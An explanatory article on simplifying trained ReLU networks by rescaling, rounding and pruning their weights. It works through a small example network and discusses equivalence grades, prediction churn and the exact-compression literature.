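# Simplifying a trained neural network by rounding its weights and removing those it does not need

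## What is being simplified, and what counts as the same behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers automatically, by small corrections, until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. Because no person chose the resulting values, such as 0.9973 and -0.0021, it is not obvious what each one is for. Simplifying a trained network means editing these values, either by moving a value to a nearby round one (rounding) or by setting values permanently to zero (pruning). Sometimes what remains is simple enough to read as a rule or a short program. The rule is useful only if the simplified network still behaves like the original, which can mean several things that are easy to confuse.

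### A network small enough to write out

A network takes numbers as inputs. Each of its hidden units multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. That function is very often ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. ReLU(2.02) is 2.02, and ReLU(-0.51) is 0. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. Larger networks stack many layers of hidden units, each layer feeding the next.

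Here is an invented network with untidy numbers like those training produces. It takes two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to 3, and its task is to tell whether they differ. The answer is yes if the output y exceeds 0.5, and no otherwise.

```
h1 = ReLU( 0.50a - 0.51b)
h2 = ReLU(-1.97a + 2.02b)
h3 = ReLU( 0.02a + 0.01b)
h4 = ReLU(-0.3a  - 0.2b  - 0.1)

y  = 2.02*h1 + 0.49*h2 + 0.03*h3 + 0.7*h4
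```

It has twelve weights and one bias that is not zero, the -0.1 in h4. Take a = 1 and b = 0. The total inside h1 is 0.50, which ReLU keeps. The total inside h2 is -1.97, which becomes 0. The third unit gives 0.02, and the fourth has a total of -0.4, so it gives 0. The output is 2.02 × 0.50 + 0.03 × 0.02, or about 1.01, and the answer is yes. Two more inputs work out the same way:

| a, b | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | y | Do they differ? |
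|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 1.01 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 2.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | yes |
| 3, 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.08 | no |

The network is right on all sixteen possible pairs. On the four equal pairs y is at most 0.08, and on the twelve unequal pairs it is at least 0.97.

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a network gives the right answer, so here it is 100%. Training rarely optimizes accuracy directly, because a tiny change to one weight usually changes no answers, and so accuracy can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weight. Training instead minimizes a loss, a penalty that varies smoothly with the weights. A network that chooses among several answers outputs one score per answer and picks the answer with the highest score. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores into probabilities and gives each example a penalty of -ln(p),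 where p is the probability assigned to the right answer. The penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. The network's loss is the average penalty over all the examples.

### Why simplify a network in order to read it

People usually round or remove weights to make a network take less memory or run faster, but this doesn't make it readable. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the space of a 32-bit one but can still have any of 256 values, and removing nine tenths of a billion weights leaves a hundred million.

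Mechanistic interpretability is concerned with reading trained networks to work out how they compute their answers. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares the weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program, which determine what the program does but have to be reverse-engineered. Rounding helps because a reader who sees a weight of 0.9973 can't tell whether its difference from 1 matters. If replacing it with 1 changes no answer, the extra digits were not needed for the answers, and the reader can reason about "multiply by 1" instead. Deleting a weight helps even more, because it removes a connection that the reader would otherwise have to explain.

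*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center, includes a network with ten weights whose task is to identify the smaller of two numbers. It gets about one input in 13,000 wrong. After analysing it, the researchers could write by hand a version in which every weight is +1 or -1, and that version makes no errors.

At a much larger scale, making a network easier to read can make it slower. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. They describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and deploy, but the circuits, the parts of the network that carry out one task, are small and have few enough connections for a person to trace. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse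 Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary dense networks.

These models had their zeros imposed during training, though, and deleting weights from a finished network is riskier. Voss and colleagues usually look only at the largest weights because there are too many small ones to inspect, and they admit they don't know how much of the network's behaviour depends on the small ones. If someone deletes the small weights and then finds a simple rule, that rule may not describe the original network.

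How closely a simplified network must match the original depends on what the reader wants to claim. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that someone understands a network if they can use knowledge of its mechanism to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal. A simplified network that only matches the original's score is a poor guide to how the original behaves on arbitrary inputs.

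### Five grades of sameness

Write f for the original network and g for the simplified one. Roughly from strongest to weakest, "the same behaviour" can mean:

| Grade | Condition | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical outputs | f(x) = g(x) for every input x | nothing in the outputs |
| 2. Close outputs | f(x) and g(x) are less than ε apart for every x in a stated range | answers that were nearly tied |
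| 3. Same answers | the winning answer matches for every x | the scores, by any amount |
| 4. Same accuracy | the share of right answers matches | which inputs come out right |
| 5. Same average loss | the average penalty matches | which inputs come out right, and how many |

The first three have exact definitions in work on equivalence checking, which tries to prove such claims for a given pair of networks. In *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022) call the first "strict equivalence" and remark that it is often too strong a requirement. Rounding almost never preserves it, though some other changes to the weights do.

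To decide whether outputs are close, one has to choose both the error ε and a way of measuring distance. Suppose f gives three answers the scores (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and g gives them (0.25, 0.6, 0.15). The largest single change is 0.10, the straight-line distance is 0.12, and the sum of the changes is 0.20. With ε at 0.15, the pair counts as close by the first two measures but not by the third. Closeness also doesn't carry over from one step to the next, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues point out. Ten edits that each move the output by just under 0.01 can together move it by nearly 0.1, so anyone who simplifies in stages has to compare the result with the original every time.

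The range of inputs matters as much as the size of the error. The a-and-b network is right on every pair from 0 to 3, but its output on equal pairs rises by about 0.025 each time both numbers go up by 1. At (20, 20) it reaches 0.508, which gives the wrong answer, "they differ". A simplified version could correct that mistake or keep it, and a test on the sixteen small pairs would not show which. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) defines both close outputs and same answers over a given set of inputs. It recommends close outputs for networks that predict a quantity and same answers for networks that sort inputs into classes.

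Neither of those two conditions guarantees the other, but they are connected by the margin, the gap between the winning answer's score and the runner-up's. If every score can move by up to ε, the winner may drop by ε while the runner-up gains ε, so the answer is safe only where the margin is at least 2ε. In the a-and-b network, only y moves and the 0.5 threshold stays fixed, so a margin of ε is enough. The smallest margin is 0.42, at (3, 3), so any network whose y stays within 0.42 of the original on the sixteen pairs gives the same sixteen answers. The answers can also stay the same when the scores change a lot. Doubling all four weights in the formula for y changes none of the answers, but it raises y at (3, 0) from 3.03 to 6.06.

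A simplified network can also perform as well as the original without behaving the same way. The hand-built network with weights of +1 and -1 outperforms the trained one it came from, but it fails the test of same answers because it gives a different answer wherever the trained network errs. An engineer would welcome the improvement, but the hand-built network can't be used to predict the trained network's mistakes.

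### How far two equally accurate networks can differ

The agreement rate is the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. Researchers more often report its complement, the disagreement rate, or "churn". Both can be computed on any relevant inputs, without correct labels, because the original network's answers serve as the reference.

Two networks that are each 95% accurate on the same 100 inputs can disagree on anywhere from none to ten of them. They never disagree if they make the same five mistakes, and they disagree on ten inputs if the first is wrong on inputs 1 to 5 and the second on inputs 6 to 10. They can't disagree on more than ten, because at least one network must be wrong wherever their answers differ, and they make only ten errors between them. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove the general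 lemma that disagreement is at most the sum of the two error rates.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), gives lower and upper limits on how often two networks can disagree. If their error rates are e1 and e2, they disagree on at least |e1 - e2| of inputs and at most e1 + e2 (or 1, if the sum is larger). *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which can disagree on anything from 1% to 19% of inputs. Whether a reported disagreement is large therefore depends on the networks' accuracy. A disagreement of 2% is the highest possible for two networks that are 99% accurate, but very low for two that are 70% accurate.

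Real pairs of networks often disagree much more than the lower limit requires. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same image classifier five times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Accuracy barely varied between runs (91.66% ± 0.12), but two runs disagreed on 7.96% of the test pictures on average. This is nearly half the maximum of about 16.7% that the lemma allows at that accuracy. Disagreement was more common on pictures that a network had misclassified, but it also occurred on pictures it had classified correctly.

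Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, found larger gaps with small ReLU networks that predict properties of molecules and materials. They trained pairs of networks on separate random resamplings of the same data. Across nine datasets, the accuracies of the paired networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, while their answers differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. On one drug-discovery dataset, the average difference in accuracy was 1.8 points, and the two networks classified 16.1% of the molecules differently.

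The networks in each of these pairs were trained separately. A simplified network starts from the original's weights, so its answers should stay closer to the original's, although compression changes some answers too. Even so, if both networks are 95% accurate, they can still agree on anywhere from 90% to 100% of inputs.

### Loss, and what no comparison of outputs can settle

Average loss is weaker still, because it doesn't determine even the number of right answers. With ten inputs and two possible answers each, one network might give the right answer a probability of 0.6 every time, while another gives it 0.95 on eight inputs and 0.095 on the other two. Both have an average loss of about 0.51, but the first is 100% accurate and the second is 80% accurate. Accuracy doesn't determine the loss either, since a network that gives every right answer a probability of 0.99 is also 100% accurate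 but has a loss of 0.01. The table places accuracy above loss only because accuracy at least counts right answers.

Researchers who prune networks to interpret them nevertheless often use the loss as their target, because it changes smoothly enough to guide an automatic search. Gao and colleagues, for instance, look for the smallest circuit that brings the loss on a task down to a set value, normally 0.15. This shows how small a part of the network can do the task about that well, but checking whether that part gives the same answer as the whole network on each input requires a separate measurement.

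Klabunde and colleagues distinguish functional similarity, which compares networks' outputs, from representational similarity, which compares the values inside them, and note that two networks can match in the first but differ in the second. As an extreme example, a printed list of the sixteen pairs, each with its value of y, matches the a-and-b network perfectly on those pairs but has no hidden units. A simplified network is faithful if it computes its answers the way the original does, and none of the five grades establishes that.

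## Changes to the weights that leave the function exactly as it was

Some edits to a network's weights leave its output unchanged, because many different lists of weights compute the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts two lists in the same equivalence class if such edits can turn one into the other. Someone who wants to simplify a network can start from any list in its class, and some are much easier to round than others.

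### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the function. The output is a sum of their contributions, which is the same in any order, so h1 and h2 in the a-and-b network can swap places if each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. Four units have 24 possible orders, and 32 have about 2.6 × 10^35.

Rescaling changes the weights themselves. It works because ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for any positive c. If x is positive, both sides equal cx. If x is zero or negative, so is cx, and both sides are 0. The rule fails for negative c. For example, ReLU(-1 × 1) is 0, but -1 × ReLU(1) is -1.

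Take a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weight v. Multiplying w and b by c makes the unit's value c times as large, and dividing v by c cancels the change:

```
(v/c) * ReLU(c*(w·x + b)) = v * ReLU(w·x + b)
```

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so scaling by some values of c can introduce tiny rounding errors. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using only powers of two, which rescale binary numbers exactly.

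Han and colleagues also list a change to the output layer that adds the same constant to every answer's score. The probabilities stay the same, so the answers and the loss do too, although the scores change.

### Removing and merging units

A ReLU unit fires when its total is positive. If it never fires on any allowed input, its value is always 0 and it can be removed. In the a-and-b network, h4 has the total -0.3a - 0.2b - 0.1, which is at most -0.1 when a and b are not negative. Its outgoing weight of 0.7 is the second largest in the formula for y, but deleting h4 does not change y for any allowed input. Outside those inputs, the deletion can change y. At a = -1 and b = 0, for example, h4 would fire and add 0.14 to y.

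The opposite case is a unit whose total is never negative. ReLU then has no effect, so the unit is just a weighted sum. This is true of h3, whose total is 0.02a + 0.01b. Its contribution to y can therefore be written as 0.0006a + 0.0003b, without a hidden unit.

Folding h3 away requires a direct connection from the inputs to the output, which a standard layered network lacks. Such a network can still drop an always-active unit if its output equals a weighted sum of the outputs of other always-active units in the layer, plus a constant. Suppose three always-active units compute p = a + 1, q = b and r = 2a + 3b + 1. Then r = 2p + 3q - 1. If r has the outgoing weight v, one can delete r, add 2v to the outgoing weight of p and 3v to that of q, and subtract v from the next unit's bias. If every unit in a layer is always active, the layer is linear and can be absorbed into the next one.

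Two units can also merge if the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. If the second unit's value is always c times the first's, removing the second and changing the first's outgoing weight from v1 to v1 + c × v2 leaves the function unchanged. In the a-and-b network, the incoming weights of h2 are close to -4 times those of h1, but the units can't merge because the multiple is negative, so h1 responds when a is larger and h2 responds when b is larger.

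### Why scale has to come before rounding

With h4 gone, multiply the incoming weights of h1 by 2, those of h2 by 0.5 and those of h3 by 50, and divide each outgoing weight by the same factor:

```
h1 = ReLU( 1.00a  - 1.02b)
h2 = ReLU(-0.985a + 1.01b)
h3 = ReLU( 1.00a  + 0.50b)

y  = 1.01*h1 + 0.98*h2 + 0.0006*h3
```

For non-negative inputs, this network gives exactly the same y as the original.

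Rounding the original weights to integers would have broken the network. The outgoing weight of h2 is 0.49, which rounds to 0. At a = 0 and b = 1, h2 is the only unit that matters, so y drops from 0.99 to 0 and the network wrongly classifies the two numbers as equal. It makes this mistake on all six pairs in which b is larger. In the rescaled network the same weight is 0.98, which rounds to 1, and y at (0, 1) is then 1.

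The size of a single weight therefore means little until the scale is fixed. Multiplying the incoming weights of h3 by 0.01 instead of 50 would give it an outgoing weight of 3, the largest in the network, without making h3 more important. Rescaling can't change the product of the weights along a path from input to output. This product is 0.50 × 2.02 = 1.01 for the path from a through h1, and 0.0006 for the path from a through h3.

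The factors 2, 0.5 and 50 were chosen by hand to bring the incoming weights close to simple values. Cha and colleagues use a fixed rule instead. They divide each unit's incoming weights and bias by their combined length (the square root of the sum of their squares), multiply the outgoing weight by that length, and sort the units. Any two networks that differ only by reordering and rescaling then end up in the same standard form. Applied to the a-and-b network, the rule gives outgoing weights of about 1.44, 1.38 and 0.0007, which makes it obvious that h3 is unimportant. But the incoming weights of h1 become 0.700 and -0.714, which are further from whole numbers than before, so a form that is good for comparing networks can make them harder to round.

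Cha and colleagues showed that the arbitrary scale of a network's weights can mislead an analysis of them. They chose six shapes and trained small ReLU networks, each to compute from a point's coordinates whether it lies inside one particular shape. They then trained a simple classifier to identify which shape a network represented from summary statistics of its weights, such as their mean and largest value. The classifier was right on 96.7% of 120 test networks. Reordering the units made no difference, but rescaling them cut its accuracy to 21.7%, not far above the 16.7% expected from guessing. When the researchers fixed the scale before computing the statistics, accuracy was 97.5% whether or not the units had been rescaled.

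### Rescaling a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time, and its hidden units feed into one another at the next step. If h(t) is the list of hidden values after step t, the network computes

```
h(t) = ReLU(W h(t-1) + U x(t) + b)
y    = V h(T)
```

where T is the last step. The matrix W holds the weights between hidden units, so each of these weights is outgoing for one unit and incoming for another. To rescale the units, choose a positive factor for each and place the factors on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros elsewhere. The new hidden values are D h(t). Because the factors are positive, D can move inside the ReLU, and the same function now has these weights:

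```
W becomes D W D^-1
U becomes D U
b becomes D b
V becomes V D^-1
```

The weight from unit j to unit i is multiplied by d_i/d_j, the ratio of the two units' factors. If unit 1 feeds unit 2 with a weight of 0.25 and unit 2 feeds unit 1 with a weight of 4, then setting d_1 = 1 and d_2 = 4 makes both weights 1.

Rescaling can change less here than in the a-and-b network. A unit's weight to itself is multiplied by d_i/d_i, which is 1, so rescaling can't turn a self-connection of 0.9973 into 1. Rescaling also preserves the product of the weights around any loop, so if the two weights in the example had been 0.5 and 4, no choice of factors could have made them both 1. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center rescaled their recurrent networks before reading them, and MIPS, an automatic method for turning recurrent networks into programs, also begins by putting the networks into standard forms.

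### When a smaller network can compute the same function

For one kind of network, there is a complete answer to the question of when an exact reduction exists. The network has a single hidden layer and uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function between -1 and 1, in place of ReLU. With one input x, it computes

```
f(x) = d + a1*tanh(b1*x + c1) + ... + ah*tanh(bh*x + ch)
```

Sussmann proved in 1992 that a smaller network can compute exactly the same function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, lists them with the edit that each one allows:

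| Condition | Edit that removes one unit |
|---|---|
| A unit's outgoing weight a is 0 | Delete the unit |
| A unit's incoming weight b is 0 | Delete the unit and add its constant value, a × tanh(c), to the output bias |
| Two units have the same b and the same c | Merge them and add their outgoing weights |
| Two units have opposite b and opposite c | Merge them and subtract one outgoing weight from the other |

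The last edit works because tanh(-z) = -tanh(z), and ReLU has no equivalent identity. Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that applies all the edits and always reaches the smallest possible network. Its running time grows slightly faster than the number of units, because sorting the units brings the matching ones together.

These conditions require exact equality. If the weights were drawn at random, the probability that any of the conditions held would be zero. Training isn't random, but it also rarely produces a weight of exactly 0. It is more useful to ask how few units the network would need if we could first move every parameter by at most some small ε.

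We can easily tell whether at least one unit could be removed by looking for a weight close enough to 0 or two units that nearly match. But Farrugia-Roberts proves that deciding whether the network could shrink to a given number of units is NP-complete. A proposed answer is easy to check, but no known method finds the answer in a reasonable time for every large network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Part of the difficulty is deciding which units to group. Suppose four units have the same bias, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights of 1.00, 1.15, 1.30 and 1.45, and ε is 0.1. Moving the first two incoming weights to 1.075 and the last two to 1.375 makes two matching pairs, so two units are enough. Farrugia-Roberts's fast approximate method leaves all four separate, because it adds a unit to a group only if the unit is within 0.1 of the group's first member.

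The proof concerns the worst case, and a person can try every grouping in a network with only a few units. But in a large network, failing to find a much smaller network this way is weak evidence that there isn't one. A nearby reducible network is not an exact replacement because it only computes a similar function, and how similar has to be measured.

### Finding removable units with a solver

In a ReLU network with several layers, it can be hard to tell whether a unit ever fires. For h4, the signs of its weights were enough to tell, but whether a unit in a later layer fires depends on which combinations of values the earlier layers can produce. Running the network on many examples isn't enough, because a unit that fires on none of them may still fire on another allowed input.

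Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, settle the matter with a mixed-integer solver, a program that finds the best solution to a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They describe each ReLU unit with a variable z that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off:

```
total = h - s
0 <= h <= M*z
0 <= s <= M*(1 - z)
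```

Here h is the unit's value, s is a spare variable and M is a large constant. When z is 1, s must be 0, so h equals the total. When z is 0, h must be 0 and the total can't be positive. The solver then searches for the largest and smallest totals that any allowed input can produce. If the largest is negative, the unit never fires, and if the smallest is positive, the unit is always active.

The tests of the method used networks with two hidden layers that classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Any image with pixel values between 0 and 1 counted as an allowed input, and 31 networks were trained for each setting. After ordinary training, the method could not remove any units from any of the networks.

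It succeeded only on networks trained with L1 regularization, an added penalty on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty can leave a unit's weights so much smaller than its bias that the bias alone decides whether the unit is on. These are the results for networks with 100 units in each hidden layer:

| L1 penalty | Accuracy | Units removed, first layer | Units removed, second layer | Reduction in network size |
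|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.00% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 98.14% | 18.6 | 11.1 | 14.9% |
| 0.0005 | 97.14% | 36.7 | 24.9 | 30.8% |

All of the reduction came from removing units that never fired. The most heavily penalized networks also had many always-active units, about 36 in the first layer and 58 in the second, but the method could not merge any of them.

Solving a separate problem for each unit is slow. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) sped up the search. A unit is neither always on nor always off if one input turns it on and another turns it off, so they first run the training examples through the network to rule out as many units as possible. The solver then looks for inputs that rule out several more at once. When no input can rule out any more, the solver has proved that every remaining unit is always on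 or always off.

This method was typically 183 times faster than the earlier one on networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. It could handle networks with two layers of 800 units or five layers of 100. With an amount of L1 regularization that did not reduce accuracy, it removed about 20% of the units and 40% of the connections from MNIST networks, and up to 56% of the connections from CIFAR-10 networks. These reductions do not change the outputs, but they depend on training the network with L1 regularization. For a network already trained in the ordinary way, the 2020 result of zero removable units is the better guide.

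### Whether a standard form helps a reader

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights, and one set of weights may be easier to read than the other. Researchers have recently begun to test this by giving language models a network's weights as text and asking what the network does.

In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) used recurrent ReLU networks with 1,218 weights that play a repeated two-player game. In each round, the network takes the opponent's last move as input and outputs one of two actions. Some networks came directly from a compiler that turns a strategy into weights and leaves its structure visible. Others computed the same kind of strategy, but their units were reordered, rescaled and padded to hide the structure. A mid-sized DeepSeek model, without tools, had to give the network's action after each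 of fifteen histories of the opponent's moves. A reply counted as correct only if all fifteen actions were right.

The model got 21 of 21 tables exactly right for the undisguised networks and 13 of 15 for the disguised ones. This is weak evidence that the disguise matters, because if it had no effect and the two failures fell at random among the 36 replies, both would land in the disguised group one time in six. Both failures involved the same strategy, and in both the model listed the correct actions shifted by one position.

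The results of a second task suggest the opposite. The model had to recover the network's whole strategy, which Crayton checked on every sequence of up to ten opponent moves. On the six strategies available in every form, it succeeded in 16 of 18 attempts with undisguised weights and 18 of 18 with disguised ones. It also succeeded in all 18 attempts with networks trained in the ordinary way, so a tidy form was not necessary at this size. The study covers only one language model, and the first task included no trained networks.

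Cha and colleagues tested the standard form more directly, with the shape networks described above. They asked four OpenAI models to name the shape from the printed weights of 60 networks. Each model saw the original weights, a reordered and rescaled version, and the standard form. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 60, with two figures where the researchers ran the same test twice:

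| Model | Original weights | Disguised | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 52, 54 | 47 | 51, 55 |
| Sol | 50, 52 | 49 | 54, 51 |
| Terra | 42, 36 | 29 | 42, 43 |
| Luna | 21, 18 | 19 | 20, 18 |

Terra did much better with the standard form than with the disguised weights, Astra and Sol did slightly better, and Luna did about the same. No model clearly did better with the standard form than with the original weights. The standard form seems to undo the damage of an awkward scale, but these networks' original scale wasn't particularly awkward.

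A model's answers also vary between repeated runs when nothing has changed. In a follow-up planned in advance, Cha and colleagues collected three answers each from Astra and Sol for every original and every disguised network, 720 answers in all. The disguise lowered Astra's accuracy from 88.3% to 81.1% and Sol's from 86.7% to 79.4%. The estimated range for each drop excludes zero. But a stricter test of whether the disguise changed the overall pattern of answers was inconclusive for both models (p = 0.162), and with so few repeats it could easily have missed a real effect.

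A language model can answer correctly without understanding the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly identified one as trained on CIFAR-10, with 90% confidence. After Ahmed shuffled the values within each of that network's arrays, which reduced its accuracy to 7.78%, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. When Ahmed changed only the order of the ten outputs, Claude correctly found which outputs belonged together but gave them the wrong class names, apparently from memory of the usual order. Ahmed ran each control only once. Crayton's tables are harder to fill in from memory because their entries are specific actions that can be checked against the network.

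## Rounding weights, and how far each can move before an answer changes

Reordering and rescaling don't change a network's function, but rounding almost always does. If the change is small enough, the network's answers stay the same, and for a small network we can calculate how small it has to be.

### How a small change reaches the answer

If each weight w_i into a unit changes by d_i, the unit's total moves by

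```
d1*x1 + d2*x2 + ... + dn*xn
```

Changing a weight has no effect when the weight's input is 0, and ten times as much effect when the input is 10 as when it is 1.

Suppose a unit has 100 inputs of size at most 1, and we round its weights to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Each weight moves by at most 0.05. In the worst case, every weight moves by 0.05, every input has size 1, and all the changes shift the total in the same direction, so the total shifts by 100 × 0.05 = 5. The typical shift is much smaller because errors of opposite sign cancel. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between -0.05 and 0.05, each has a standard deviation of 0.1/√12, or about 0.029. The standard deviation of the total is then √100 × 0.029, or about 0.29, when every input has size 1.

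Rounding errors aren't always independent. If all 100 weights are 0.04, each rounds to 0, and the total drops by 4 when every input is 1.

ReLU never enlarges a change, so a unit's value moves by no more than its total does. But the next layer can enlarge the change, because it multiplies the changed values by its own weights, adds them up, and adds its own rounding errors. If 100 hidden units can each shift by 5 and each feeds the output with a weight of 1, these shifts alone can move the output by up to 500. In a recurrent network, errors can also build up from step to step. Worst-case bounds are therefore useful mainly for small networks. For larger ones, it is better to measure how far the scores move on real inputs.

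An answer can't change if every score moves by less than half the margin. So if no score moves by more than ε on any test input, the two networks agree on every test input where the original network's margin is above 2ε. The fraction of test inputs with such a margin is therefore a lower limit on the agreement rate.

Suppose the rounded weights in the 100-input example feed the scores directly. A margin above 10 would guarantee that rounding doesn't change the answer, but a much smaller margin is usually enough. The difference between two scores typically shifts by √2 × 0.29, or about 0.41, so with a margin of 1 the chance that rounding reverses them is under 1%. Answers are most likely to change on inputs whose top scores were nearly tied.

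### The a-and-b network with whole-number weights

After rescaling, every weight that matters in the a-and-b network is within 0.02 of a whole number. The exception is the 0.50 inside h3, but h3 has an outgoing weight of 0.0006, which rounds to 0 and removes the unit. Rounding the rest gives

```
h1 = ReLU(a - b)
h2 = ReLU(b - a)

y  = h1 + h2
```

At most one of the two units is active at a time. The first gives the difference when a is larger and the second gives it when b is larger, so y is the distance between the two numbers. The rule "answer yes if y exceeds 0.5" now means "answer yes if the numbers are at least 1 apart".

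On the sixteen pairs from 0 to 3, rounding moves y by at most 0.076, which is less than the smallest margin of 0.42, so no answer changes.

The two networks give different answers for some larger numbers. Besides its error at (20, 20), the original outputs 0.49 at (28, 27), so it wrongly classifies them as equal. The rounded network is right for every pair of whole numbers, so it describes the original accurately only when the numbers are small.

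### Flat and steep directions

The margin has to be checked input by input. To estimate the effect of rounding on a whole set of examples at once, researchers usually approximate the loss. If d is the list of changes to all the weights, then for small changes

```
L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ d·H·d
```

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives whose entry H_ij is the rate at which the slope for weight i changes as weight j moves. The last term is half the sum of d_i × H_ij × d_j over all i and j.

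Training pushes the loss towards a low point, where the slopes are close to 0, so the effect of a small change in the weights often depends mostly on how sharply the loss curves. Moving the weights in a sharply curved direction raises the loss quickly, while moving them the same distance in a flat direction barely changes it.

Consider two weights whose inputs are nearly always equal. The unit then depends almost entirely on the sum of the weights. Suppose both diagonal entries of H are 10, both off-diagonal entries are 9.9, and g is 0:

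| Change | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|
| first weight up by 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| both weights up by 0.05 | 0.0498 |
| one up by 0.05, the other down by 0.05 | 0.0003 |

Raising both weights does about 200 times as much damage as moving them in opposite directions, so the nearest round value is not always the best one. For example, if both weights are 0.45, rounding each to the nearest whole number changes their sum from 0.9 to 0. Rounding one up and the other down gives a sum of 1, which is much closer to 0.9.

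Steepness also depends on scale. Rescaling a ReLU unit so that its incoming weights are 10 times larger and its outgoing weights 10 times smaller makes the second derivatives for the incoming weights 100 times smaller. A change of 0.05 then does less harm when made to an incoming weight and more when made to an outgoing one. It is often better to measure a weight's change relative to its size. Subia-Waud and Dasmahapatra (2022) tested this in *Weight Fixing Networks* on ResNet-18, an image classifier with about eleven million weights. They added random noise to one layer at a time, either in proportion to each weight or at the same level for the whole layer. For the same average amount of noise, accuracy held up much better when the noise was proportional.

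Some weights also affect the loss far more than others. *LEAN* (Rahaman and Bhunia, 2026) estimated the damage from corrupting a stored weight by multiplying the size of the loss's slope with respect to that weight, measured on a batch of examples, by the distance the weight would move. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the estimate for the most sensitive weight was at least 10,000 times the median, and the top 1% of weights accounted for 19.5% of the total. The corruption was a memory fault that flips a weight's sign bit, which moves it much further than rounding normally would. But the flip moves every weight in a layer by the same distance, so differences within a layer come from the slopes. A single limit for the whole network on how far weights can move is therefore likely to be too strict for most weights and too loose for a few.

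### Choosing the round values

The usual procedure for rounding has five steps:

1. Fix the scale of the units and choose the allowed values.
2. Choose a threshold for how far a weight may move.
3. Round the weights that are within the threshold, nearest first.
4. Compare the result with the original network.
5. If it has changed too much, undo the last step or retrain the weights that are still free. Then continue with the remaining weights.

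How much rounding helps a reader understand the network depends on the set of allowed values. Rounding to whole numbers can move a weight by up to 0.5 regardless of its size, so a weight of 0.3 becomes 0. Powers of two (such as ¼, ½, 1 and 2) are closer together near zero, so no weight has to move by more than a third of its own size. Rounding to very closely spaced values hardly changes the network but makes it little easier to understand. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) converts trained weights to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000 to measure how complicated they are. This turns 0.9973 into 739/741, which is no simpler to read.

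Some weights will be close to round values by chance. If the weights were spread evenly, 10% of them would be within 0.05 of a whole number, and 20% would be within 0.05 of a multiple of one half. There must be clearly more weights near 1 than an even spread would produce before the cluster is evidence that the value matters.

Ivan (2022), in *Bit-wise Training of Neural Network Weights*, shows that weights rounded to whole numbers can still lie on a very fine grid. After ordinary training, Ivan divided the weights in each layer by the smallest nonzero one and rounded all of them to integers at once. The grid was so fine that some integers in LeNet, a small digit classifier, exceeded 100,000. Ivan then overwrote the lowest binary digits of every weight with zeros, ones or random values. The sign mattered most, followed by the two highest binary digits, while the lowest six could take any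 value with little effect on accuracy. This suggests that a much coarser grid would have given similar accuracy, but Ivan did not measure how many individual answers changed.

### All at once, one at a time, or with compensation

Rounding every weight at once needs only one comparison with the original network. But if the rounded network breaks, that comparison doesn't show which weight caused the failure.

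Rounding one weight at a time reveals this, but it takes one test per weight, which is easy with 400 weights and impractical with a billion. The order also matters, because rounding one weight can change the effect of rounding another. In the two-weight example, moving either weight up by 0.05 raises the loss by 0.0125, but moving the other up afterwards raises it by a further 0.037. Each test therefore has to include all the rounding done so far.

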